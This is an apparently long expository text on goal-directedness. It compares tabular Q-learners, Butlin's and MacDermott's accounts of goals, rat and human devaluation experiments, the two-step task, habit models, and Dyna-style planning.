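A move in a game may earn nothing now but make a high score possible later. DQN can learn to make such a move, because Q-learning passes credit back from the later reward. AlexNet has no use for this ability, since no answer affects the next picture. From this contrast, Butlin draws two conditions for being an agent:

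1. The system produces some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. Information about how outputs affect later inputs influences it, and its function is to promote a particular kind of feedback over whole episodes.

Any system that meets these conditions also has a goal in Butlin's sense. The idea resembles a common account of function in biology. Hearts exist because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, so pumping blood is the heart's function. Learning can similarly give functions to parts of a system. The system as a whole has a goal when we can explain its outputs by what they tend to contribute to reward over an episode.

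The maze program meets both conditions. It goes right at a given square because going right there previously led to the exit several moves later. But temporal-difference learning alone isn't enough to meet both conditions. The agent in the corridor fails the first because it followed a fixed policy while learning values, so what it learned had no effect on what it did. Whether a program has a goal can also depend on a single setting. A Q-learner with γ set to 0 seems to fail the second condition because its updates ignore everything after the next reward.

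On this view, whether a program is an agent depends largely on its history. An engineer could record the trained maze program's choice on every square and use supervised learning to produce a copy that makes the same choices. Butlin denies that this copy is an agent, because its training did not respond to the results of its own moves. A program that plans with a map supplied by its programmer isn't an agent either, because it hasn't learned. A trained Q-learner remains an agent after its learning is switched off, because its past learning still explains its moves.

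One could object that whether a system has a goal depends on how it produces its outputs now. Butlin replies that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning when it responds, so it would be hard to tell them apart on that basis. This is a good defence of the distinction between agents and classifiers, but it also means that having a goal in this sense is no evidence of reasoning. The maze program and its copy do the same thing at every square, yet only one of them has a goal. Butlin also points out that psychologists use "goal" in a different sense when they contrast goal-directed behaviour with habit.

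### Goals as predictions of behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that we are justified in ascribing mental states such as goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. On this view, a system's history and inner workings matter only insofar as they affect what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

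They begin with a possible goal, written as a utility function that gives each outcome a score. They then work out how agents with that goal would behave at every level of skill, assuming that the agents are otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision, these are Boltzmann policies, in which a parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. The measure takes the β that best predicts the real agent and compares its predictions with random guessing:

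goal-directedness = max over β of E[log π(a) − log(1/n)]

Here π(a) is the probability the Boltzmann policy gives to the agent's action, n is the number of available actions, and E is the average over the agent's behaviour. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gets log ½, or −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

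We can apply the same formula to the maze program when it is on the square next to the exit. One of its four moves leads out of the maze, and we can give that move a utility of 1 and the others a utility of 0.

| Behaviour on the square next to the exit | Score |
|---|---|
| Picks any of the four moves at random | 0 |
| Never takes the exit, and picks equally among the other three moves | 0.29 |
| Takes the exit, but makes a random move a tenth of the time | 1.04 |
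| Always takes the exit | 1.39 |

The program starts training with the behaviour at the top of the first column, which scores 0, and ends with a score of 1.04 if it keeps exploring. The second row may seem odd because the measure detects any systematic relation to the utility, including avoidance. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give avoidance a negative sign instead.

On this measure, a trained table, a supervised copy of it and a program that searches a map all get the same score if they make the same moves, so we can't use the score to tell which of them reasons. A low score can also come from inability rather than the lack of a goal. A mouse that wants the cheese but can't smell it may wander at random and score 0. Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to correct for this by first measuring an agent's capabilities and then measuring how fully it uses them on a task.

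*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also examines the network's internal activity. It trains probes, simple programs that read information from that activity, to recover how the agent represents its surroundings and its planned moves. Researchers can then judge the agent's actions against those representations. If an agent walks away from a goal because it represents the goal in the wrong place, its behaviour may still be consistent with pursuing that goal.

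Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such method can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections use extreme cases, such as a maze that contains no cheese. Every path is then equally good for getting cheese, so wandering is indistinguishable from searching. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives 0 here, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest possible score in this case. This seems a minor problem, since a score of 0 can mean that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal.

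Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how much detail a goal's description should have is harder to answer. A mouse that heads for cheese might be after that particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. We can always describe a goal more narrowly or more broadly, and the mouse's behaviour may fit many descriptions equally well. Looking inside the agent doesn't solve this problem, because researchers still have to decide which goals to look for. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

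Some goal attributions are still better than others. An observer chooses which goals to compare, but the agent's behaviour determines which one predicts it better. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so researchers moved it to separate the two goals. Moving the exit in the maze would likewise separate "go to the exit" from "go to that corner". The program would eventually go to the new exit if it were still learning, but would keep going to the corner if learning were switched off. The best description of its goal therefore depends on whether we count the update rule as part of the agent.

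### Goals that combine with other goals and new knowledge

Bowling and colleagues have a different worry about defining goals by behaviour. If a goal is just a policy, an intelligent agent only has to carry out that policy or put it in another form, and doesn't have to work out how to achieve the goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make room for this reasoning by treating goals as representations inside an agent that direct behaviour toward what is likely to achieve them and combine with other representations. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury can form the goal of running it without getting injured, and will build up distance gradually. If they then learn that stretching prevents injuries, they will add it to their routine. Abel and Ho present these two roles as features that most formal accounts try to capture, not as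 strict conditions for having a goal.

They also distinguish the form of a goal from its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, because doubling every reward would leave the best policy unchanged. Rewards combine into values as words combine in a language, and the meaning of those values is a ranking of policies. This distinction lets us ask both what an agent's representations stand for and whether they combine in the right way.

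Behaviours usually can't be combined directly. In one of Abel and Ho's examples, a rat has one route that collects a big cheese and a small blue one, and another that collects the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes sends the rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. The rat has to combine the goals first and then work out a route.

Adding tables of values can fail too. Suppose a Q-learner has learned one table for food and another for water. Going left leads to a fork where it can have a full portion of either, worth 1, but not both. Going right leads to a smaller portion of each, worth 0.7 apiece. Without discounting, the tables contain these values:

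| Move | Food table | Water table | Sum of the tables | Most it can actually get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Right | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

An agent that added the tables would go left and get less reward. The food table's values are calculated as if the agent will choose food at the fork, and the water table's as if it will choose water, because Q-learning's update uses the maximum value over the next actions. A designer can add the two rewards and retrain the program, but then the designer has combined the goals, and the program has to learn the consequences by trial and error.

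Goals may also affect which situations an agent needs to tell apart. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of someone walking to a park. All routes are equivalent until the person also wants coffee on the way, and then the routes that pass the café form a separate group. The maze program can't add distinctions like this to its table. If the programmer wanted it to fetch a key before leaving, the table would need separate entries for being on each square with and without the key, which makes 94 states instead of 47.

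The Q-learner also has trouble using new knowledge. If a wall in the maze came down and opened a shortcut, a program with a map could record the change and immediately plan a new route to the same goal. The Q-learner would have to happen upon the shortcut before its values could reflect it. It combines old estimates with new experience, but only for moves it has made. Abel and Ho regard the ability to combine goals with knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Psychologists look for this ability in animals by making a familiar reward less desirable after training.

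## The test psychologists use to tell goal-directed action from habit

Psychologists arrived at this test after decades of dispute over what an animal learns when it learns to get food. Around 1900, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, which holds that when a response leads to something satisfying, its connection to the situation grows stronger. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever is more likely to press the next time it sees the lever. The food strengthens the connection but isn't part of it, so the rat doesn't have to know that pressing brings food. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, recall that psychologists of this school compared learning to a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing ones.

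Edward Tolman thought rats learn more than this. In his view, a rat in a maze builds a "cognitive map" of what leads where, and can use it later for purposes it didn't have while exploring. The earliest evidence came from a 1929 experiment by Blodgett, which Sutton and Barto describe. One group of rats found food at the end of a maze from the start of the experiment. Another group ran the same maze without food and seemed to learn little. When food appeared, the second group quickly caught up with the first. The law of effect can't easily explain this, because no food had strengthened any of the second group's turns. The maze program would not catch up this way. Without rewards, every TD error is zero, so its table would still contain only zeros when the food appeared.

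Dolan and Dayan describe a similar result with levers. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for either water or a salt solution. Experimenters later deprived the rats of salt and let them press again, though the lever now delivered nothing. The rats that had worked for the salt solution pressed more, so they had learned that the solution was salty even when saltiness made no difference to them.

Tolman's supporters also pointed to rats that stop at a junction and look back and forth before choosing. Rats that do this more learn better, and they do it less as they master a maze. This fits the idea that they begin by searching a mental map and end with something more automatic. But that idea is hard to test in mazes. Experimenters can't fully control what a rat sees as it moves about, and rats may have special mechanisms for spatial layout, or may just approach places they associate with food. Later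 researchers therefore returned to experiments with levers.

### Two criteria and a test for each

Most psychologists now use a definition from Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* summarises it as combining two kinds of information, what an action causes and how valuable that outcome is. Only the outcome's present value counts, so a rat's lever press is goal-directed if the rat presses because pressing brings pellets and it wants pellets now.

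Contingency degradation tests whether the animal knows what its action causes. A rat first learns to press for pellets, and then the experimenter begins to deliver pellets whether or not it presses. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the usual measure of how much an action contributes to an outcome:

ΔP = P(outcome given the action) − P(outcome given no action)

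If a press brings a pellet a tenth of the time and no pellets come otherwise, ΔP is 0.1. If the experimenter adds free pellets, so that a pellet also arrives in a tenth of the moments without a press, ΔP falls to zero. A press still brings a pellet as often as before, but the rat would get just as many by doing nothing. Rats trained this way do press less, according to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*.

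A Q-learner could also pass this test without any knowledge of causes, given enough experience of the new arrangement. It stores a value for waiting as well as one for pressing, and each free pellet raises the value of waiting. Once the two values are equal, any small penalty for pressing makes the Q-learner choose waiting.

Outcome devaluation changes what an outcome is worth to an animal while the animal has no chance to perform the action that produces it. In one common version, a rat learns to press a lever for pellets and pull a chain for sugar water. The experimenter then lets it eat pellets until it wants no more. If the rat then favours the chain, the current value of the pellets is affecting its choice.

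### The rat experiments

The best-known devaluation study is *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981). Hungry rats got one kind of food by pressing a lever and another kind regardless of what they did. The experimenters then made half the rats averse to the food they had earned and the other half averse to the free food. When they returned the rats to the lever, which no longer delivered food, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than those averse to the free food. This happened in two experiments, one that gave the foods on separate days and one that alternated them within each session.

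Sutton and Barto write that, to create the aversion, the experimenters retracted the lever, gave the rats free access to sugar pellets for 15 minutes, and then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. By the third session, the injected rats ate no pellets. In the test a day later, they pressed the lever less from the start. Pressing the lever had never made them sick, because the lever was retracted during the sessions with injections.

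Adams and Dickinson needed control rats because illness might make any rat less active or less fond of the chamber. The control rats had also acquired an aversion to a food, and later tests confirmed that it was just as strong. The two groups differed only in which food they disliked, so the difference in pressing must have been related to the food that pressing used to bring.

It is equally important that the lever delivered nothing during the test. Suppose a Q-learner has a value of 1 for pressing, the pellets are now worth −1, and α is 0.5. If pressing still brought pellets, the value would fall to 0 after one press and to −0.5 after two. The learner would soon stop, and an observer might think it had worked out that pressing was now bad. When pressing brings nothing, the value falls to 0.5 and then to 0.25, just as it would for a learner for which the free food was devalued instead. Trial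 and error during the test therefore can't produce a difference between the groups.

Adams and Dickinson explained the result by proposing that the rats combined two pieces of knowledge, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. Sutton and Barto note that not every psychologist accepts this explanation, though most accept something like it. The rats didn't stop pressing altogether, and Dickinson suspected that the remaining presses were habit.

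Rats may have to learn from experience how good a food is when they are full before they can use that knowledge in a decision. Balleine trained hungry rats to press for pellets, then tested them when they were no longer hungry. The rats pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets while not hungry.

In a further experiment, Adams (1982) had some rats make 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before devaluing the pellets. Devaluation sharply reduced pressing in the rats with less training. It had little effect on the others, which if anything pressed more vigorously. Repetition seemed to have turned a goal-directed action into a habit. This doesn't always happen. Dolan and Dayan write that habits form most readily when the animal has a single action and a single outcome, and when the reward depends partly on how much time has passed.

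### The same test in a small maze

Sutton and Barto use an imaginary rat to show why a model-free learner fails the devaluation test. The rat turns left or right at the start of a maze, then left or right again at a second junction, and ends up in one of four boxes:

| Turns | Reward at first | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0 | 0 |
| Left, right | 4 | 1 |
| Right, left | 2 | 2 |
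| Right, right | 3 | 3 |

With enough training and no discounting, a Q-learner learns a value of 4 for turning left at the start and 3 for turning right. It goes left, then right, and collects a reward of 4. The experimenter then puts the rat directly into the box where it collected that reward, and this time it finds a reward of only 1.

A rat with a model can use this discovery on its next run. It changes one entry in its record of what the boxes contain and traces the four routes again. The best it can get is now 1 by going left and 3 by going right, so it turns right twice, without first having taken the left-hand route and been disappointed.

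The Q-learner, by contrast, has stored values for turns, and it made no turns when the experimenter put it in the box. Its value for going left at the start is still 4. With α at 0.5 and no random moves, this is what happens when it runs the maze again:

| | Value of left at the start | Value of right at the start | Value of the second turn, on the left-hand route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | 4 | 3 | 4 |
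| After run 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| After run 2 | 3.25 | 3 | 1.75 |
| After run 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.38 |

The learner goes to the poor box three times before it changes its route. The first run doesn't affect the value of turning left at the start, because the drop in value spreads back one junction at a time, as credit did in the corridor. With α at 0.1, the learner would visit the poor box 12 times.

### Matching habits to model-free learning

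The similarity between the Q-learner and an overtrained rat suggested a theory of why animals have habits. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that animals have a model-based and a model-free system. Each system selects an action and estimates how reliable its predictions are, and the animal follows the more reliable one. In Sutton and Barto's summary, the model-based system is more reliable early in training because it combines short predictions, such as which junction a turn leads to, and these become accurate with little experience. The model-free system has to learn long-run reward totals, which takes longer. With practice, its values become accurate, while planning still suffers from gaps in the model and from the shortcuts needed to search many possible futures. The model-free system then controls the animal's actions, and behaviour becomes habitual.

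This explains Adams's result with 100 and 500 presses. Habits are also useful because looking up a stored value is quicker than planning. Studies of brain damage also fit the idea of two systems. Dolan and Dayan report that rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, become insensitive to devaluation early in training, while rats with damage to a neighbouring part stay sensitive even after extended training. Damage to two areas of the prefrontal cortex produces a similar contrast.

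These findings support a division between goal-directed action and habit. They give less support to the claim that habits come from model-free learning, because damage to a brain region doesn't reveal what kind of computation the region carried out. To test that claim, researchers needed a task on which model-free and model-based learning would lead to different choices.

### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed such a task for people. On each of 201 trials, a person chooses between two symbols. One symbol leads to one screen (say, pink) 70% of the time and another (say, blue) 30% of the time, and the other symbol has the opposite odds. Each screen offers another choice between two symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the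 person has to keep learning.

The informative trials are the ones with an unusual transition. Suppose someone chooses the symbol that usually leads to pink, gets blue instead, and wins. A simple model-free learner credits the symbol it chose and becomes more likely to choose it again. A model-based learner concludes that the blue screen is worth reaching, and that the other symbol is the better way to reach it. If the win raises the best option on the blue screen from 0.5 to 0.6 while pink stays at 0.5, the symbols are worth:

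usually pink: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

usually blue: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The two learners therefore react differently to the last trial:

| Last trial | Simple model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, won | More likely to repeat | More likely to repeat |
| Unusual screen, won | More likely to repeat | More likely to switch |
| Usual screen, lost | More likely to switch | More likely to switch |
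| Unusual screen, lost | More likely to switch | More likely to repeat |

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people and found signs of both patterns. Winning made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but the size of this effect depended on whether the transition had been usual. A mix of the two kinds of value fit their choices best, with a median weight of 61% on the model-free values and 39% on the model-based ones. The weights varied considerably from person to person.

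In the brain scans, activity in the lower part of the striatum reflected model-free TD errors, as researchers had long found, but it also reflected model-based predictions. The model-based influence was stronger in people whose choices were more model-based. This was a surprise to Daw and colleagues, who had expected the activity not to depend on the structure of the task. One explanation they suggest is that a planner helps to train a model-free system, which then stores the planner's recommendations and can follow them later without planning. Scans of this kind can't confirm this, because they can't separate the different sources of activity in the region.

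Later studies have often found a similar mixture. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, people with alcohol use disorder had an average weight of 0.63 on a scale where 1 is fully model-based. The weight was not significantly related to the severity of their disorder.

It is less certain exactly what the mixture measures. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave people little incentive to be model-based, so a low weight may partly mean that planning wasn't worth the effort. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare also argued in 2020 that someone who plans with a mistaken model of the task can look partly model-free. When they gave people more detailed instructions, most choices became model-based. Some later versions present the task as a story. In *Dissecting the interplay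 of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, people choose spaceships that fly to one of two planets, and they know that a ship may not reach its usual destination.

Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in simulations in 2015 that the opposite mistake is also possible, because some model-free strategies can look model-based. For example, a Q-learner's state might include where it last won. After enough trials, it could learn that after a win on the blue screen, the symbol that usually leads there tends to win. It would then switch symbols after an unusual transition and a win, as a planner would, without storing which symbol leads to which screen. As with the noughts-and-crosses player, an observer can't tell from the choices alone how the agent made them.

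### Habits without values

A more basic objection to the match is that habits may not involve values at all. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out that a long tradition in psychology treats habits as the product of repetition, whether or not the action was rewarded. Someone who always turns left out of the front door may do so on a day off because they have done it so often, not because turning left has a high expected return.

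*Habits without values* (2019) turns this idea into a computational model in which an agent strengthens whatever action it has recently taken. A simple rule of this kind is:

H ← H + α(1 − H) for the action taken

H ← H + α(0 − H) for every other action

H is the strength of an action in a given situation. If α is 0.1, an action that starts at 0 reaches a strength of about 0.88 after 20 repetitions. The rule looks like a TD update, since it moves a stored number toward a target. But it has no term for reward, so the strength changes by the same amount whether the action led to food, nothing or an electric shock.

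Such a system can't discover what is worth doing, so Miller and colleagues combine it with a goal-directed one. In their simulation, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is. After 1,000 trials, the reward probabilities swap. The goal-directed part soon learns that B is better, but the habit part keeps favouring A until the agent has consistently chosen B for some time. A Q-learner would lower its value for A as soon as A stopped being rewarded. The value-free account therefore better explains why people and animals tend to repeat their choices regardless of the results. Daw and colleagues also found this tendency in the two-step task, in addition to the effects of reward.

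Miller and colleagues also draw on evidence from the brain. Studies of brain damage show that habits and goal-directed action depend on fairly distinct areas, but signals for model-free and model-based values overlap, mostly in areas that support goal-directed action. They therefore suggest that both kinds of reinforcement learning belong to a single goal-directed system, and that habits belong to a separate one. TD learning would then no longer count as habit, but this would not change the behavior of the Q-learner in the maze, which would still visit the poor box three times.

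Part of the disagreement is about terms. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* notes considerable confusion about what "model-free" implies, since some theorists take it to mean stored links between stimuli and responses. A table of action values contains more than such links, so it can rank an action the agent has rarely taken above one it has taken hundreds of times, if the rare one brought more reward.

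*Habits as action sequences* (Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine, 2014) gives another account, in which a habit is a series of actions that the animal has joined into one unit. A well-trained rat might treat pressing the lever, going to the food tray and eating as a single action. It can still choose between that sequence and another based on how each has turned out. But it no longer considers each step, so a change in the pellets' value may not affect its choice, because the pellets come in the middle of the sequence. On this account, a rat could fail the devaluation test even though it plans, because it plans with whole sequences rather than individual actions.

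Balleine and Dezfouli also argue in *Hierarchical Action Control* that showing an action is a habit isn't straightforward. Sensitivity to an action's consequences and to their value is good evidence that the action is goal-directed. Insensitivity is only the absence of an effect, which can have many causes. For example, the animal may not have learned that the food is now bad. Experimenters can check for this by offering the food freely and seeing whether the animal eats it, and Garrett and colleagues (2023) include this step in the design they simulate. But experimenters can't rule out every other explanation in the same way.

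### Trying to produce habits in people

In a small laboratory study of 31 people, Tricomi and colleagues (2009) found that repetition turned goal-directed action into habit. After three days of pressing keys for snacks, people kept pressing for a snack they no longer wanted, while people with one day of training pressed less for it.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce such habits and failed each time. In one experiment, people pressed foot pedals to avoid mild shocks to their wrists. Some had six training trials and others had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the person that no more shocks would come there. Longer training did not make people more likely to go on pressing the useless pedal.

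Two of the five experiments closely copied the snack study. In one, people with a day of training made about 2,100 presses on average, and people with three days made about 11,400. The experimenters then let them fill up on either chocolate or popcorn. Both groups pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, by similar amounts. In a faster version of the test, people pressed on about 22 of 27 occasions for the snack they still wanted and on fewer than 3 of 27 for the other one. The people with more training more often said they had pressed without having to remember to, so an action can apparently come to feel automatic while it still depends on whether the person wants the result.

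De Wit and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have affected the results. They reminded participants every day that there was no need to press for food they didn't want, whereas Tricomi and colleagues gave this reminder only on the first day. People outside the laboratory also have years to form habits, rather than three days. *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* reviews evidence from several fields and concludes that human habits operate independently of goals. The failed experiments don't refute that conclusion, but they show that a few thousand repetitions don't reliably make people fail the test.

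They also affect how to interpret the failures that researchers do find. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding for devalued outcomes, which many researchers took as a sign of unusually strong habits. De Wit and colleagues think weak goal-directed control is the more likely explanation. The title of the contingency study mentioned earlier suggests another possibility, that people with the disorder can know what their actions cause without using that knowledge to guide what they do.

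### TD learners and the devaluation test

A rat or a person can fail the devaluation test for several reasons. When a Q-learner that uses a table fails, we can read the program to find out why. The table records how much reward tends to follow each move but not what the reward consists of. Suppose the maze exit led to a supply of pellets and the pellets then became worthless. No entry in the table refers to pellets, so the table would stay the same until the program next made the final move. The program meets neither of Dickinson and Balleine's criteria, and its moves are not goal-directed in the psychologists' sense. It can still have a goal in Butlin's sense, which depends on how learning shaped its moves and not on what controls them now.

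The failure is also temporary if learning stays on. The Q-learner in Sutton and Barto's maze can't change its choice before trying the old one again, but it does change its route on the fourth run. Averaged over hundreds of runs, its behaviour would appear to follow the changing worth of its outcomes very well, so we can't assess a TD learner by whether its behaviour eventually suits its circumstances.

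A fair test also requires that the agent has some evidence of the change. Someone who drives to a restaurant without knowing it has closed isn't acting from habit. A model-based program would also go to the poor box if nothing had updated its record of the box's contents. In the maze example, the model-based learner and the Q-learner both visit the box and find a reward of 1 there, but only the model-based learner can apply this to the choice at the start.

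But a model-free learner can pass if its state contains the right information. Suppose a light at the start of the maze indicates whether the left-hand box contains 4 or 1, and the Q-learner has trained with the light both on and off. Its table then has separate values for each case, so when the light changes, it takes the other route at once, without predicting what it will find. It can do this only for changes it has met in training, so a tester could detect this by devaluing a different box. Agents that store which states tend to follow which, called a successor representation, can also handle some new changes without searching ahead. Passing a devaluation test therefore shows that an outcome's current value affects the agent's choice, but not how the agent uses that value.

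Failing the test is also no evidence about whether the update rule is a form of reasoning, because the test examines a choice the agent makes before it has had a chance to update the relevant values.

For a program with a table, the test only confirms what we could have read in the code. It is more useful for an agent with a large neural network, which may represent outcomes and their worth even if a model-free rule trained it. Much like Adams and Dickinson with their rats, researchers who study such an agent have to change the worth of an outcome and see what the agent does.

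## Where value updating ends and planning begins

The Q-learner kept going back to the poor box because nothing in its table connected the box with the first turn. Dyna, a design that Sutton proposed in 1990, gives a value learner a record of which moves lead where. The program draws imagined steps from this record and learns from them as if they had happened, but it doesn't search the record before it moves.

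Sutton and Barto describe a simple version, Dyna-Q, which does the following on every step:

1. Pick a move, usually the one with the highest value, and make it.
2. Apply the Q-learning update to the reward and next state that followed.
3. Store that reward and next state in a second table, the model, under the state and move that produced them.
4. Pick at random a state the program has visited and a move it has tried there. Look up in the model what followed, and apply the same Q-learning update to that. Do this n times before the next real move.

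With n at 0, the program is an ordinary Q-learner.

After one walk through the corridor from A to B to C, with γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5, only V(C) is above zero, at 0.5. A TD learner needs two more walks before V(A) changes. A Dyna program can make its extra updates without another walk. It can update B from the stored step to C, which raises V(B) to 0.225, and then update A from the stored step to B, which raises V(A) to 0.10. If it keeps repeating the three stored steps, its estimates for A, B and C approach their true values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

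Sutton and Barto tested Dyna-Q in the 47-square maze, averaging over 30 repetitions. The maze program is the version with no imagined steps.

| Imagined steps per real step | Runs before the program performs about as well as it can |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 25 |
| 5 | About 5 |
| 50 | 3 |

The first run took equally long in every case, because there was no reward to learn from until the program found the exit. Halfway through the second run, the program without imagined steps had still learned only the final move. The program with 50 was also still wandering near the start, but had already worked out good moves for much of the maze.

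### Working backward from a change

Most of Dyna-Q's imagined steps change nothing in its value table. At the start of the second run, only one value in the table is above zero, so nearly every imagined step leads from one square with a value of zero to another.

Prioritized sweeping chooses the steps more carefully. When a value changes, the program uses its model to find the moves that lead to that state and calculates how much updating each one would change its value. Moves whose values would change by more than a small threshold go into a queue, with the largest change first. The program updates the move at the front, repeats the search from that move's starting state, and continues until the queue is empty or it is time to act. In the corridor, this takes three updates, first C, then B, then A. Sutton and Barto report that prioritized sweeping often finds the best route through a maze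 5 to 10 times faster than Dyna-Q. It also solved a puzzle about steering a rod around obstacles, which had 14,400 potential states.

Plain TD learning also carried credit backward through the corridor, but only because the agent kept walking through it. In prioritized sweeping, the program goes from updating C to updating B because it has a record that B leads to C.

A program can also work forward, updating only the states it is likely to reach. Sutton and Barto give the example of a simulated racetrack where a car can reach 9,115 states, only 599 of which lie on the best routes. A method that swept through every state needed about 253,000 updates. One that updated only the states the car entered on simulated drives needed about 128,000 and found routes that were just as fast.

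### The argument that learning and planning are the same activity

Sutton and Barto define planning as any computation that takes a model and uses it to produce or improve a policy. By that definition Dyna-Q plans, and it does so with the rule it uses to learn. They write that people have exaggerated the contrast between deliberate planning and trial-and-error learning. They don't go on to say that learning is reasoning, but their account suggests an argument for it:

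1. Planning consists of value updates applied to simulated experience.
2. Learning from experience consists of the same updates applied to real experience.
3. Where the experience comes from doesn't change what kind of operation an update is.
4. So if planning is reasoning, learning from experience is reasoning too.

The claim that planning consists of value updates applies even to a chess program, which searches a tree of possible moves. Sutton and Barto show that this search breaks down into one-step updates. The program starts from the furthest positions and works back, giving each position a value based on the best position that can follow it. They argue that deep search works well because it concentrates the updates on positions that may be about to occur.

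Sutton and Barto acknowledge an exception to this claim. Some programs search through whole plans instead of states, for example by reordering a list of errands, and may not use values at all. The argument therefore covers only planning that works through states.

Dyna-Q uses exactly the same update for learning and planning. Methods that plan by averaging over every outcome in a model use nearly the same update as Q-learning, and the two are identical when a move has only one possible result and the learning rate α is 1.

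Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a step in reasoning need not be reasoning on its own. A shop till does the same sums as a person working out whether they can afford a holiday, but only the person is reasoning. The difference may be that the person chose the sums and combined them to answer a question. Prioritized sweeping selects updates by how much they would change its value estimates, whereas a Q-learner updates whichever state it has just left.

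The argument also works in reverse. Someone who is sure that learning from experience isn't reasoning can conclude that Dyna's planning isn't either. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, by Kool, Cushman and Gershman, describes Dyna in a way that fits this conclusion, with the model generating extra training examples for a model-free learner.

### What a model adds

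The most doubtful premise is that the source of the experience makes no difference. A model lets an agent consider things that have never happened to it, whereas a Q-learner without a model can update a move's value only after making the move. Dyna-Q takes little advantage of this because its model contains only moves it has made, though a series of those moves can form a route it has never taken. A chess program that knows the rules can evaluate positions that have never occurred in any game.

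A program can also use a model to answer new questions. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a predictive model, which can be used to answer almost any question about the future given enough computing time, and a predictive representation, which stores the answers to certain questions in advance. The maze program's table is a predictive representation. It stores how much discounted reward will follow each move, but we can't use it to find out whether the route will pass through the top left corner. A program with the layout could find out by tracing the route. Dyna-Q has the layout too, but uses it only to generate more updates.

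Simulated experience can also be false. Sutton and Barto let Dyna-Q learn a route around a barrier and then, after 3,000 steps, opened a shortcut on the other side, which the program never found. Its model still had that side blocked, so more planning made it less likely to explore there. A modified version, Dyna-Q+, did find the shortcut. It adds a bonus to the simulated reward for each move, and the bonus grows with the square root of the time since it last made that move.

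When its model is out of date, Dyna-Q makes the same kind of mistake as someone with an out-of-date map. An update from a real step can't go wrong in this way, because the step did happen, even if it was unusual. The source of the experience therefore matters a lot to what an agent can take into account and how it can be mistaken. It doesn't affect the arithmetic of a single update, and the premise is strictly limited to that. If reasoning requires representing possibilities and drawing on them, the similarity between the updates doesn't show that a model-free learner reasons.

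### Planning at the moment of choice

Dyna-Q does all its planning in the background. When it chooses, it looks up four numbers, just as the maze program does. A program that plans at decision time computes new values for each choice and then usually discards them.

Many programs combine value updating with planning. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, learned the values of positions by TD learning. Before each turn, it searched a few moves ahead and used the learned values to evaluate the positions where the search stopped. Searching deeper improved its play but took longer.

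People may do something similar. Kool and colleagues describe a theory called "planning until habit", in which a person plans a few steps ahead and uses stored values for everything after that. Mehdi Keramati and colleagues tested this in 2016 by adding a third step to the two-step task. People's choices looked model-based for the second step and model-free for the third. Under time pressure, their choices looked model-free for both steps.

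On this theory, the number of steps a person plans can vary from none to all of them, and most differences along the scale are matters of degree. The change from none to one is a difference in kind, because the agent has to represent what each move leads to rather than only compare numbers stored for its moves. Sutton and Barto call a one-step search of this kind an "almost degenerate" case of planning, but it still lets new information about the next state affect the choice immediately.

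### Replaying past experience

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) point out in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that a Dyna program can replay steps stored from past experience instead of generating imagined ones from a model. In the maze, the two methods are equivalent because Dyna-Q's model entry for a move is what happened the last time the program made it.

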